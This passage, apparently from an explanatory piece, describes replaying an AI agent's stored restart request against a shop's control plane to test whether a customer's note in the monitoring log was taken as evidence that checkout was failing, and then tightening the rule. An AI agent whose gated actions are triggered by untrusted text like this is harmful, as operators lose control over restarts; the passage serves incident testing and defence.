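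The control plane is ordinary software, so one replay with each log should be enough. The engineer sends it the agent's stored restart request with the monitoring data from that night, and must set the test machine's clock to the time of the incident. Otherwise, the control plane will reject the data as more than two minutes old and seem to have worked correctly.

If the control plane allows the restart with the original log but refuses it with the edited one, the restart was allowed because a customer's note was used as evidence that checkout was failing. The shop can change the rule to ignore text from customers and replay the request with the original log, which the control plane should now refuse. The shop should also replay a request from a night when checkout really had failed, to check that the new rule still allows a necessary restart.
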